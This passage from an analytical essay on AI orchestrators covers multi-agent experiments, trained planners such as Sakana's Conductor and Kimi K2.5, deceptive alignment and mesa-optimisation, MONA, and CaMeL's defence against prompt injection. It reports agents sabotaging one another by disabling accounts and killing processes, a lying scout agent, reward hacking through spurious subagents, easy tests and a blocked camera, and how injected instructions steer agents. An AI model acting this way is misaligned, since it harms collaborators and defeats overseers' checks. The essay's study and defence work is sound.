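A later experiment suggests that a prompt alone may do little to create a hierarchy. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 agents each spent 12 hours building a text-based game. One version of the prompt named an agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. Another assigned roles to teams, and a third only told the agents to form teams and cooperate. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad. Anthropic doesn't report how often agents disobeyed the chief executive, so perhaps they followed bad orders. But it doesn't describe the chief executive as having any control over the other agents'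 tools or machines, whereas in Research only the lead agent can start subagents, and it receives their reports.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has firmer limits on delegation. According to Anthropic's documentation, its built-in subagents inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them, and most have a restricted set of tools. One, Explore, can read files but not change them. rickhigh's *Claude Code and Agent SDK Subagents* describes a setting that developers can use to stop a subagent from starting its own subagents. An instruction not to delegate might usually work nearly as well, but the setting holds even when the model tries to delegate.

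The Research system can respond to surprises, within its limits. Anthropic found that telling an agent when a tool is failing, and letting it adapt, "works surprisingly well". Over a whole run, the lead agent and its subagents therefore pass the test from *Discovering Agents* about as clearly as the ReAct loop does.

### What a central orchestrator adds

Anthropic compared one team with one agent, while *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared five arrangements using the same prompts and tools. The current version covers 260 configurations, with six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

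The arrangements included a single agent, three workers whose outputs the program simply joined together ("independent"), three workers under an orchestrator ("centralized"), three agents debating as equals, and a hybrid of orchestration and debate. Comparing the centralized and independent teams gives the best idea of what an orchestrator adds. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score.

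| Benchmark | One agent | Central orchestrator | Independent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

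The orchestrator helped most on financial questions, where one worker could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. It did badly on PlanCraft, where each step depends on the one before. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. The orchestrator assigned the recipe lookup to one worker, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the lookup took one step and every worker could already see the inventory.

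The centralized team beat the independent one on five of the six benchmarks. Its overall average success rate was 46.3%, compared with 46.6% for the single agent and 37.0% for the independent team, so the orchestrator recovered almost all of what was lost by splitting up the work. A team of agents that debated as equals did slightly better, at 47.7%, so a team can apparently get this benefit without an orchestrator.

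The orchestrator barely improved performance on BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark whose tasks are most like those of Anthropic's Research system. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because Kim and colleagues allowed an average of only 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial and didn't tune the prompts for each arrangement. A research system can spend hundreds of thousands of tokens on one question. On a small budget, coordination uses tokens that the workers need for reasoning.

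However, the comparison may be less even than Kim and colleagues intended. They say they matched the computing budgets, but their settings allow a single agent ten iterations and the three workers in a centralized team up to 45 in total. The two software benchmarks also used only 20 tasks per configuration. The large differences on Finance Agent and PlanCraft are more reliable than the small ones.

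The study also tested mixes of strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus. In all three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers, which seems to go against Anthropic's choice of its strongest model as lead. The gaps were only two to five percentage points on 100 questions, so the result is inconclusive.

### Does the orchestrator catch errors?

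Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with a central orchestrator, which checks the workers' results before using them, amplified errors by a factor of only 4.4.

Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from the tokens in the record of each run, to measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. The figures are not ratios of failure rates, since a single agent failed 53.4% of the time and a team couldn't fail 17.2 times as often. The overall success rates imply that independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and centralized teams almost exactly as often.

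The study's regression doesn't show that amplification explains performance either. The coefficient for error amplification is 0.014 (*p* = 0.658). If amplification had no effect, chance would produce a coefficient at least this far from zero about two times in three. The sign is also the opposite of what the explanation predicts, since more amplification goes with slightly more success. One related term suggests that amplification does more harm where a single agent already performs well (−0.080, *p* = 0.022), but it isn't significant after the study's correction for testing 19 coefficients.

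Kim and colleagues accept that error amplification is not significant and say that overhead and efficiency explain the differences better. But the direct effects of those two measures aren't significant either. The regression could hardly have separated the measures' effects, because each arrangement has the same value for a given measure on all six benchmarks. With five arrangements and five such measures, several explanations will fit equally well. So the regression doesn't rule out that catching errors matters, but the contrast between 17.2 and 4.4 isn't evidence that it does.

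Their classification of errors is more convincing and more modest. Workers in independent teams left out facts established earlier in the task at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 8.3% under an orchestrator. Contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. The orchestrator introduced new errors, such as misread messages, at a rate of 1.8%.

### A small model of error catching

A simple calculation shows why a checker could still be valuable. Suppose four workers each do one part of a job, each gets its part wrong with probability *p* = 0.05, and one uncaught error spoils the result. Without a check, the chance that at least one error survives is

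1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>4</sup> = 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 18.5%

Now add an orchestrator that catches three errors in four, so *d* = 0.75. Each worker's part then contains an uncaught error with probability 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, and the chance that any error survives is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))<sup>4</sup> = 1 − 0.9875<sup>4</sup> ≈ 4.9%

The check lowers the team's failure rate to about that of one worker. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives these formulas for any number of workers. The first result is 3.8 times the second, close to the ratio of 3.9 between Kim and colleagues' two figures, but Banu warns against treating Kim's figures as values in this model. In the model, a team of *n* workers can't fail more than *n* times as often as one worker, and the independent teams in the study had only three workers.

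The calculation assumes that the workers' errors are independent and that the orchestrator catches every kind of error at the same rate. Neither is likely if the workers and the orchestrator all run on the same model. In the experiments Anthropic published in August 2026, 18 of 30 agents starting a project at the same time named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". When a group of agents had to make something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

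Shared weaknesses do the most damage if the orchestrator has them too. Suppose half of the workers' errors come from a misconception that the orchestrator shares. If it misses all of those and catches three in four of the rest, its overall catch rate drops to 37.5%, and an error survives in about 11.9% of runs instead of 4.9%. A test run by code, or a checker based on a different model, may help more than a second reading by the same model.

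The catch rate also depends on which model does the checking. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to make decisions based on reports from four scouts, much as a lead agent relies on its subagents' reports. One scout sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a careful reader could find the contradictions, but nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

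An orchestrator that can reject wrong results can also reject correct ones. If it discards 5% of the correct results in the example above, it loses at least one in about 17.7% of runs, nearly as often as the unchecked team made an error. The user may never find out, because a discarded finding looks the same as one that nobody made. Land's judges made this kind of mistake when they passed over correct attempts at a puzzle.

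A finding that only one worker has made is probably the most likely to be lost. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and the decisive evidence was scattered among individual agents. With most models, groups chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, while groups running Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. These agents voted as equals, so the experiment doesn't test an orchestrator directly, but a lead that reads four reports and trusts what most of them agree on would make the same mistake.

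### Folding subagents back into the main loop

If a single agent with all the facts does so well, are the subagents needed? Anthropic's advice in 2026 leans toward using fewer of them. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest pattern that could work. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends them most strongly for tasks that involve exploring ten or more files, or three or more independent pieces of work.

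In a 2026 workshop, an engineer from Anthropic recommended removing subagents where possible, according to notes published by jc-aiwiki. He said many customers were moving work from subagents into the main orchestrator because newer models can keep track of more information. He made exceptions for running many searches in parallel and for getting a review from a model that hasn't seen the earlier conversation.

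His example was Stock Pilot, a fictional assistant that manages a shop's inventory. It began with a 400-line prompt and twelve tools, three of which were subagents. This version passed 62% of its evaluation. One failure came from splitting the work between agents, when a subagent worked out an order correctly but the orchestrator couldn't interpret its answer. The engineer folded two subagents into the main loop and kept the third, which forecasts demand, because the customer's conversation might bias its forecasts. The final version passed 92%, at a lower cost.

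That is weak evidence for merging. The evaluation had only twelve tasks, and the engineer also shortened the prompt to 15 lines, moved the business rules into files that the model reads when needed, changed the platform and replaced most of the tools. Any of these changes could have produced the improvement. The workshop traced one error in the old version to two contradictory rules in the long prompt, which were unrelated to the subagents.

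Kim and colleagues offer some further support. They found that teams tend to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, which would mean that better models need less help from a team. They call this their most robust result, but the coefficient that passes their stricter test only shows that tasks easy for one agent are easy for teams too. The term that measures the shrinking benefit of extra agents does not pass that test (*p* = 0.105). The pattern still fits five of the six benchmarks in the table above, so it seems plausible but unproven.

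Some work is still worth splitting. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, argues that subagents are valuable mainly because they keep material out of the orchestrator's context, where everything competes for the model's attention. He bases this on a single incident and calls it exploratory. His argument agrees with Anthropic's account of subagents as filters that read a lot and report a little.

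Where a split is useful, Anthropic's experiments support a clear chain of command. Agents worked together efficiently when one could treat another like a tool, with a defined request and result, but had trouble working as equals. In one test, three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different language, without knowing about the others. They soon assumed that the others were sabotaging them and began disabling one another's accounts and killing one another's processes. Newer models often negotiated a truce; Mythos 5 did so in 98% of runs. An orchestrator that had seen all three instructions could have noticed the conflict before work began.

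Peer agents can do well when they don't depend on one another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately on assigned parts of the code. The forum group used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere. Within the parts assigned to the separate agents, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token.

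### One model in both roles

When one model both directs the work and carries it out, the orchestrator and the reasoner are no longer separate components. The model may choose the next step in one sentence and solve part of the problem in another, and the shell can't reliably distinguish the two.

Merging them gives the model no new decisions, because the lead in Research already chose the steps, wrote the instructions, accepted the results and decided when to stop. But it removes a boundary where code or a person could intervene. When a lead delegates a task, it has to write the task down, and the subagent has to write a report. A developer can log both, have code check them or require approval before the subagent starts. In a merged loop, every tool call still passes through the shell, but the division of the work may exist only in the model's reasoning, which isn't a reliable record of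 how it made its choices.

Permissions are also harder to separate in a single loop. Claude Code can let its Explore subagent read a whole project without letting it change anything. A single loop that both reads and edits needs both permissions, and everything it reads enters the context it uses to decide what to edit. Stock Pilot's new version, for example, has far fewer tools than the old one, but one of them is a command line, so what it can do now depends on what its sandbox contains and can reach.

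Step caps, payment approvals and mandatory tests still work when one loop both orchestrates and reasons, because none of them depends on which the model is doing at the time. But independent review requires separating the two, because a model that checks its work in the same context has already seen its own arguments for that work. This is presumably why the workshop kept fresh review as a reason to use a subagent.

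Cost may preserve part of the split even where capability no longer requires it. In July 2026, Willison (2026) told Claude Code to use its judgement to pick a cheaper model for each coding task and run it as a subagent. Claude saved the instruction in its memory, with a note that judgement, review and synthesis should stay in the main loop. The stronger model now decides what to delegate, which model to use and what instructions to give it. The rule it follows exists only as text in its own notes.

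## Sakana's Conductor: an orchestrator trained by reward

Willison can read, edit or delete the delegation rule in Claude's notes. Training can instead build such a rule into a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), where nobody can read it directly. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, did this with the Conductor, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose only job is to write plans for other models. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes its training and what it learned.

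### A plan in three lists

The Conductor receives a question and a numbered list of seven workers, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. It writes a short explanation, then three lists that give the worker for each step, that worker's instructions, and the earlier answers it can see.

One coding question calls a stretch of a list "complete" if it contains every value that occurs in the whole list, and asks how many complete stretches there are. In the list 1, 2, 1 there are three: (1, 2), (2, 1) and the list itself. The Conductor's plan, with the subtasks slightly shortened, was:

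```
model_id    = [2, 0]
subtasks    = ["Develop an efficient algorithm to count complete subarrays",
               "Implement the previous agent's algorithm in Python"]
access_list = [[], ["all"]]
```

Worker 2's access list is empty, so it devises a method without seeing the other workers' answers. Worker 0 then receives that method and writes the program. Ordinary code reads the lists, sends out the subtasks in order and returns the last worker's answer to the user. A plan can have up to five steps. In the main version, a worker sees either all the earlier answers or none. A variant that let the Conductor choose which earlier answers a worker sees did no better overall.

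The workers are identified by number, not name, so the Conductor can't use their reputations and has to learn in training what each one is good at. ORCH's router also learned from results, but it used a scoring formula that Zhou and Chan wrote and could only reassign two jobs.

### How the reward works

Nielsen and colleagues scored each plan after the workers had carried it out. A plan earned 0 if the code couldn't read the lists, 0.5 if the final answer was wrong and 1 if it was right. The reward included nothing about how to divide a problem, which worker to use or how much to spend.

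The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several plans for the same question. The advantage of plan *i* measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Take an invented group of eight plans. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.331.

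| Plans | Outcome | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unreadable | 0 | −1.89 |
| 4 | Wrong answer | 0.5 | −0.38 |
| 3 | Right answer | 1 | +1.13 |

Training then makes the three successful plans more likely and the other five less likely, especially the unreadable one. Once the Conductor reliably writes readable plans, the half point for a wrong answer has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it out. A group split evenly between wrong and right answers gets advantages of −1 and +1 whether a wrong answer earns 0.5 or 0. If all eight plans earn the same reward, the question contributes nothing to training.

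In the actual training, each group had 64 plans. Nielsen and colleagues used four questions per round for 200 rounds, for a total of 51,200 plans. The training set had 960 problems in mathematics, coding and general reasoning, so the Conductor was trained on at most 800 of them.

### What the Conductor adds to its workers

The Conductor averaged 77.27% across seven benchmarks, compared with 74.78% for GPT-5, its best worker. Nielsen and colleagues call this a new state of the art, which was plausible in late 2025, though all the models involved are now out of date. The largest gains over GPT-5 were on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science (87.5% against 82.3%), and BigCodeBench, which tests coding (37.9% against 32.8%).

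Some of this gain is possible without planning. Gemini alone beat GPT-5 on both of those benchmarks. Sending each benchmark to the worker that did best on it would have averaged about 75.8%, and the Conductor scored about 1.5 points higher than that.

To separate the effect of the Conductor's plans from its choice of workers, Nielsen and colleagues also had GPT-5 carry out every step of the plans on three benchmarks. GPT-5 averaged 69.8% this way, compared with 68.6% on its own and 72.9% for the full Conductor. On these tasks, picking different workers therefore mattered more than giving one worker good instructions. The instructions mattered more on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where retraining the Conductor without the ability to write subtasks lowered its score from 64.3% to 58.6%.

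That last pair of scores comes from a setting that limited each worker to 4,096 tokens and the minimum reasoning budget. The Conductor's lead looks much larger there, with an average of 72.4% on four benchmarks against 64.1% for the best single worker. But that worker reached 67.6% when it could write five times as many tokens, about the total allowed in a five-step plan. So roughly two fifths of the lead came from a higher token limit, a problem that also affected the comparison in *ORCH*.

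To test whether the training was necessary, Nielsen and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Gemini the same prompt and used them as conductors, restricted to the three strongest workers. Gemini averaged 71.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 75.6% for the trained Conductor. Almost all of that difference came from LiveCodeBench, where Gemini's plans scored 70.3% and the Conductor's 83.9%. The two were level on the science questions. GPT-5 working alone scored 82.9% on LiveCodeBench, considerably better than the untrained conductors. The researchers attribute the untrained conductors' poor results to wrong assumptions about which model is good at what, which only feedback could correct.

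### Strategies that training found

On LiveCodeBench, the Conductor learned to have Gemini and Claude plan a solution before GPT-5 wrote the final program. Early in training it had tried GPT-5 as a planner, with much worse results. For some BigCodeBench tasks, it assigned the final check to a small model, Qwen3-32B, because GPT-5 kept breaking the formatting rules. It also learned to use more steps for harder problems, with three or four for most programming problems and one or two for factual questions, even though the reward didn't penalise longer plans.

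The Conductor's prompt supplied the basic patterns for these strategies, and training mostly taught it when to use them and with which workers. Nielsen and colleagues therefore overstate the role of training when they say the strategies emerged purely from maximising reward. The prompt includes a suggestion that a worker could refine an earlier solution, along with four sample plans. In one of these, two workers try a problem independently and two more check the results. Without the samples, the score on LiveCodeBench dropped by more than nine points. Samples taken from the same kinds of problem as the training set gave worse results than samples from other kinds, perhaps because the Conductor could copy the former without exploring.

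Nobody had written an example of the oddest strategy Nielsen and colleagues report, which they call task abdication. In one plan, the Conductor asks Gemini to split the problem into subtasks and tells the next two workers to do whatever Gemini assigns them. The Conductor still chooses the number and order of workers, but a developer who logs only its plan won't see the subtasks Gemini assigned.

### Issuing a plan once, or revising it

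The plain Conductor writes its whole plan before any worker starts. If the first worker returns nonsense, the code still runs the remaining steps. A later worker may notice and fix the error, but the Conductor can't. During a run, it is like the LOOKUP-or-REASON router in the first section, but with many more possible answers. By the test from *Discovering Agents*, most of the adaptation happened in training. If someone swapped the models behind numbers 0 and 2 after training, the Conductor would presumably keep sending planning to 0 and coding to 2.

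Nielsen and colleagues then trained the Conductor for another 20 rounds to revise its plans, a process they call recursion. The code shows the Conductor its previous plan and the final answer. The Conductor can then accept that answer by returning three empty lists, or write another plan of up to five steps. The number of revision rounds has a fixed limit.

With recursion, the Conductor can respond to a result within a run. The benefits so far are small. In the cheaper setting, its score on BigCodeBench rose from 37.8% to 40.0%, about three more tasks out of 148. It got about two more science questions right out of 198, and the same number of competition mathematics problems.

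The second plans for BigCodeBench used Claude and Gemini more and GPT-5 less. Nielsen and colleagues take this as evidence that the Conductor observed GPT-5's poor results and adjusted. That may be so, but the Conductor has access only to the answer to the current question, not to earlier ones. A tendency to switch models in the second round, whatever the quality of the first answer, would produce the same shift. A better test would replace a good first answer with a bad one, keep everything else the same, and see whether the second plan changes.

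### Kimi K2.5 and ToolOrchestra

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained an orchestrator that can react throughout a task. *Kimi K2.5*, its February 2026 technical report, calls the arrangement Agent Swarm. The orchestrator has one tool that creates a subagent with a given name and standing instructions, and another that assigns the subagent a task. The orchestrator can also search, browse and run code itself.

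Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treated their reports as information from the environment, like search results. This avoids having to assign credit to each subagent, which is difficult because a team can reach the right answer even when one subagent did poor work, and the final score doesn't show which one to improve.

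The reward had three parts:

*r* = λ<sub>1</sub> · *r*<sub>parallel</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> · *r*<sub>finish</sub> + *r*<sub>perf</sub>

The last term scores the result of the whole task. Moonshot added *r*<sub>parallel</sub>, which rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because otherwise it tended to settle into doing everything alone. But the orchestrator can earn this reward by starting many subagents that have nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The *r*<sub>finish</sub> term therefore rewards the orchestrator for subtasks that subagents complete. The orchestrator might still earn that reward by handing out trivial subtasks, which is presumably one reason Moonshot gradually reduced both λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> to zero during training.

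Moonshot also limited each run by its critical steps, which count only the slowest subagent in each parallel group:

CriticalSteps = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (*S*<sub>main</sub><sup>(*t*)</sup> + max<sub>*i*</sub> *S*<sub>sub,*i*</sub><sup>(*t*)</sup>)

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The total is 1 + 30 = 31. If it divides the same work into 17, 17 and 18 steps, the total is 1 + 18 = 19. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) says this measure penalises fake parallelism. But a useless subagent adds nothing to the total if it finishes before the slowest useful one.

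On BrowseComp, Agent Swarm scored 78.4%, while K2.5 working alone scored 60.6%. The single agent reaches 74.9%, closing most of that gap, if it discards its history whenever its context fills up. The swarm beat the single agent by 6.3 points on WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, and by 16.7 points on Moonshot's own benchmark, whose tasks favor splitting up the work. Moonshot also reports that the swarm reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster. The announcement from Kimi, Moonshot's product, gives the same range for critical steps, which are different from elapsed time.

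NVIDIA's system is closer to the Conductor in size. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to work in a loop of up to 50 turns, calling search engines, code interpreters and larger models as tools. The model is rewarded only for runs that reach the right answer, and the reward is a weighted sum of several measures, including low cost, low delay and use of the tools the user prefers.

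The preference term counts calls, so it can reward unnecessary ones. If a user prefers local search for privacy, a successful run gets a higher reward for searching locally six times than once, even if one search was enough. The terms for cost and delay penalize extra calls.

Su and colleagues provide the best evidence for training an orchestrator, because they also tested the untrained version of their model with the same tools.

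| Orchestrator | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents |
| The same model after training | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents |
| GPT-5 with the same tools and models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 cents |
| GPT-5 with basic tools only | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents |

(The benchmarks test expert knowledge, factual research and multi-step tool use. The cost is an average over the first two.) Training raised all three scores and cut the cost by two thirds. Before training, the small model passed too much work to GPT-5. When GPT-5 was the orchestrator, it passed most of its work to the weaker GPT-5-mini and did far worse than it did without helpers. The trained orchestrator's lead over GPT-5 with basic tools is less certain, because OpenAI reports a higher score for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench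 (84.2%) than the orchestrator achieved. Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce OpenAI's figure.

The three projects made similar choices about what to train:

| | Conductor | Kimi K2.5 | ToolOrchestra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | A 7-billion-parameter planner | The orchestrator, a model with about a trillion parameters | An 8-billion-parameter orchestrator |
| Frozen | All the workers | Subagents copied from earlier versions | All the models and tools it calls |
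| Rewarded | A readable plan and a right answer | The task's outcome; at first also starting subagents and finishing subtasks | A right answer, then low cost, low delay and the user's preferences |

They differ more in who makes the six decisions:

| Decision | Conductor | Kimi K2.5 | ToolOrchestra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | A person | A person | A person, who can add preferences |
| The next step | The model, for a whole plan at once | The model, step by step | The model, step by step |
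| The instructions each reasoner gets | The model, or a worker it appoints | The model | The model |
| Which result is accepted | Code returns the last answer; with recursion, the model can reject it | The model | The model |
| When to stop | The model, within five steps and a cap on rounds | The model, within step limits | The model or the environment, within 50 turns |
| What the system is permitted to do | Code; a fixed set of workers | Code sets the tools, including a command line | Code sets the tools for each task |

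### Is control moving into the model?

These systems can help test the prediction in *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* that training will move control out of the shell unless someone deliberately resists this. The predicted shift includes control over tool choice, stopping and error recovery.

The handling of cost fits the prediction well. In Liu and colleagues' utility controller, an operator set a number for how much cost should matter, and code applied it at every step. In *ToolOrchestra*, such numbers exist only in the training reward. After training, the user states a preference in ordinary language and depends on the model to follow it. The model does this better than the others Su and colleagues tested, but it still determines what the preference means at each step. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), another survey, reports a broader shift in the same direction in 2025, from training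 components that answer queries to training ones that plan and orchestrate around a frozen main model.

But much of this control was already inside a model. Magentic-One's Orchestrator chose steps, wrote instructions and declared tasks complete without any special training for the role. K2.5 differs in where the rules for those choices are stored. Fourney and colleagues wrote five questions into a prompt, and a developer can quickly change any of them. Moonshot trained K2.5 on tasks that were hard to finish one step at a time, using prompts that didn't tell it to work in parallel. A developer who wants less parallel work can ask for it or limit it in code, but can't find the rule and edit it.

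Trained orchestrators can still use written rules. In Moonshot's main demonstration, K2.5 starts 32 subagents to analyse 32 recordings of a video game. Its visible reasoning refers to an instruction file with a rule to use parallel subagents for large videos, so it's hard to know how much of this decision came from training.

According to the survey of orchestration traces, Moonshot's next model, K2.6 (2026), can use up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, up from 100 and 1,500 for K2.5. The same survey found no other company that had publicly described training its orchestrator by reinforcement learning. *SwarmBench*, a benchmark from August 2026, defines an agent swarm as a system whose orchestrator chooses the model and tools of each subagent it creates. Under this definition, the orchestrator makes part of the sixth decision, permissions, which code has made in nearly every system so far.

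*ArcticSwarm* (September 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its orchestrator creates tasks, but the shell assigns each subagent its role, instructions and tools, and changes them with every assignment. Code allows at most 16 subagents per question. It also withholds the tool for sending the final report until all the work has ended or a waiting period has run out, so the orchestrator can't skip the wait by declaring itself finished.

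The prediction looks right about choosing steps and writing instructions, but only partly right about stopping, since every system here keeps a limit in code. The evidence on permissions is mixed. The sample is also biased, because most of these systems were built to show what a model can do as an orchestrator. *ArcticSwarm* at least shows that developers can still resist this shift, which the prediction allows for.

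### Learned optimisation

In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out an older worry that applies to an orchestrator trained by reward: the trained model may pursue an objective other than the reward. Training searches through possible models for one that earns a high reward. The model it finds may itself be an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. That objective can differ from the reward because training selects for behaviour on the training problems and never checks the objective directly.

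An orchestrator trained by reward could learn the wrong goal. Suppose that during training, a plan usually succeeds if its last worker finds no mistakes. A model that aimed for right answers would earn a high reward, but so would one that aimed only for the last worker to find no mistakes. Nobody could tell the two models apart on the training problems. On problems where some workers check carelessly, the second model would seek out those workers for the final check.

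The most serious case Hubinger and colleagues describe is deceptive alignment. If a model's objective extends beyond the current training step and the model understands that training could change it, it might behave as its trainers want until that danger has passed, then pursue its own objective.

It helps to separate three claims about a trained orchestrator: that optimisation shaped it, that it searches for plans itself, and that it has lasting goals. The evidence for the first is conclusive, but the first implies little about the other two. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which people have optimised to keep water in a bottle, though it doesn't search for anything.

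It is unclear whether these orchestrators search. During training, GRPO sampled 64 plans per question and favoured the best. The finished Conductor writes a few sentences of explanation and then one plan. In the published examples, it describes a single approach without weighing alternatives, which a learned rule such as "for code, use a planner, then a programmer" would explain. With recursion, it can reject a result and try again, and K2.5 and ToolOrchestra's model do something similar at every step. This is a kind of search over the course of a run, but it happens in the visible output, one attempt at a time, and doesn't show that the network compares plans internally against an objective of its own. Outputs alone can't settle that question, and none of the three papers examines its model's internals.

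None of them offers evidence of lasting goals. The Conductor starts each question with no memory of the last one, and nothing in the reported examples suggests that it has information about its training or acts to influence it. An objective stored in the weights would still be present for every new question, so the lack of memory doesn't rule out lasting goals. Spurious parallelism doesn't require such an objective or any inner search, because a model can learn to start useless subagents when a flawed reward favors doing so.

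### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, address the simpler problem of bad incentives with a method for training agents called *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action is rewarded for what happens many steps later, so a model can learn to prepare a trick that earns reward at the end. Under *MONA*, each action is rewarded only for its immediate result and for the approval of an overseer, who judges whether it looks like a good step towards the goal.

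In one *MONA* experiment, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and the reward depends on whether the program passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that easy tests lead to a final reward of 1 and thorough ones to 0.6, while an overseer would give the easy tests 0.2 and the thorough ones 0.8. Ordinary training reinforces the easy tests because they lead to a higher final reward. *MONA* reinforces the thorough ones because it scores the test-writing step only by the overseer's judgement. In the experiment, ordinary training did teach the model to write tests that were easy to pass, and *MONA* didn't. In another experiment, a simulated agent moved boxes in view of a camera. It learned to block the camera and collect extra reward under ordinary training, but not under *MONA*.

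*MONA*'s method doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. Without recursion, the Conductor acts once per question, so there is no later action whose reward could reinforce an earlier one. It does all its planning in that one action and is rewarded only after as many as five workers have finished. To get the protection that *MONA* offers, Sakana would need an overseer to read and score each plan before the workers carried it out. K2.5's orchestrator would be easier to adapt because it takes many steps. An overseer could judge each new subagent when the orchestrator creates it, and would probably object to one with nothing useful to do.

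The drawback is that the model can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognise. The Conductor's results give a rough idea of how this might affect orchestrators. When GPT-5 and Gemini replaced the Conductor, they misjudged which workers were good at programming, and an overseer with the same misconceptions would have approved their weaker plans.

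## CaMeL: a plan fixed before outside data are read

Training shapes how an orchestrator plans, but the text it reads during a run can also change what it does. In a ReAct loop, the model chooses each action based on a context that includes every web page, email and file it has read so far. Whoever wrote those texts therefore has some control over the next action, even without a role in the system. If a text contains an instruction, the model may follow it, a problem security researchers call prompt injection.

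Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces prompt injection to how applications join the user's request and outside text into a single stream of tokens. He knew of no reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of the stream and treat the other part only as text to process.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which keeps outside text away from the planning. A model writes the whole plan as a program before the system opens any outside data, and ordinary software then runs it. OpenProgram and ATLAS also keep the order of steps in a program, but they do so for reliability.

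### The two-model pattern

CaMeL builds on an earlier design by Willison (2023). *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* proposes a privileged model, which can call tools but reads only trusted text such as the user's request, and a quarantined model, which reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the Controller, sits between them. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the Controller stores the summary under a name such as `$VAR2`. The privileged model can then instruct the Controller to show `$VAR2` to the user without receiving its contents.

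Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if a programming mistake lets outside text reach the privileged model.

Debenedetti and colleagues found another weakness. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model correctly plans to send an email, but the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes, so anyone who can edit them can influence what it finds. The email could go to the wrong person even though the system took the steps it had planned.

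### One request, step by step

In CaMeL, the privileged model acts as the planner. It receives the request and a description of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

```
notes    = find_file("notes from the last meeting")
address  = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes, type = EmailAddress)
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes, type = Text)
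document = find_file(title)
send_email(to = address, body = "Here is the document.", attachment = document)
```

An interpreter, which contains no model, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and passes them to the quarantined model, which returns an address and a title. The interpreter stores both as variables. The planner wrote `address` into the program before the variable had a value, and it still doesn't receive that value.

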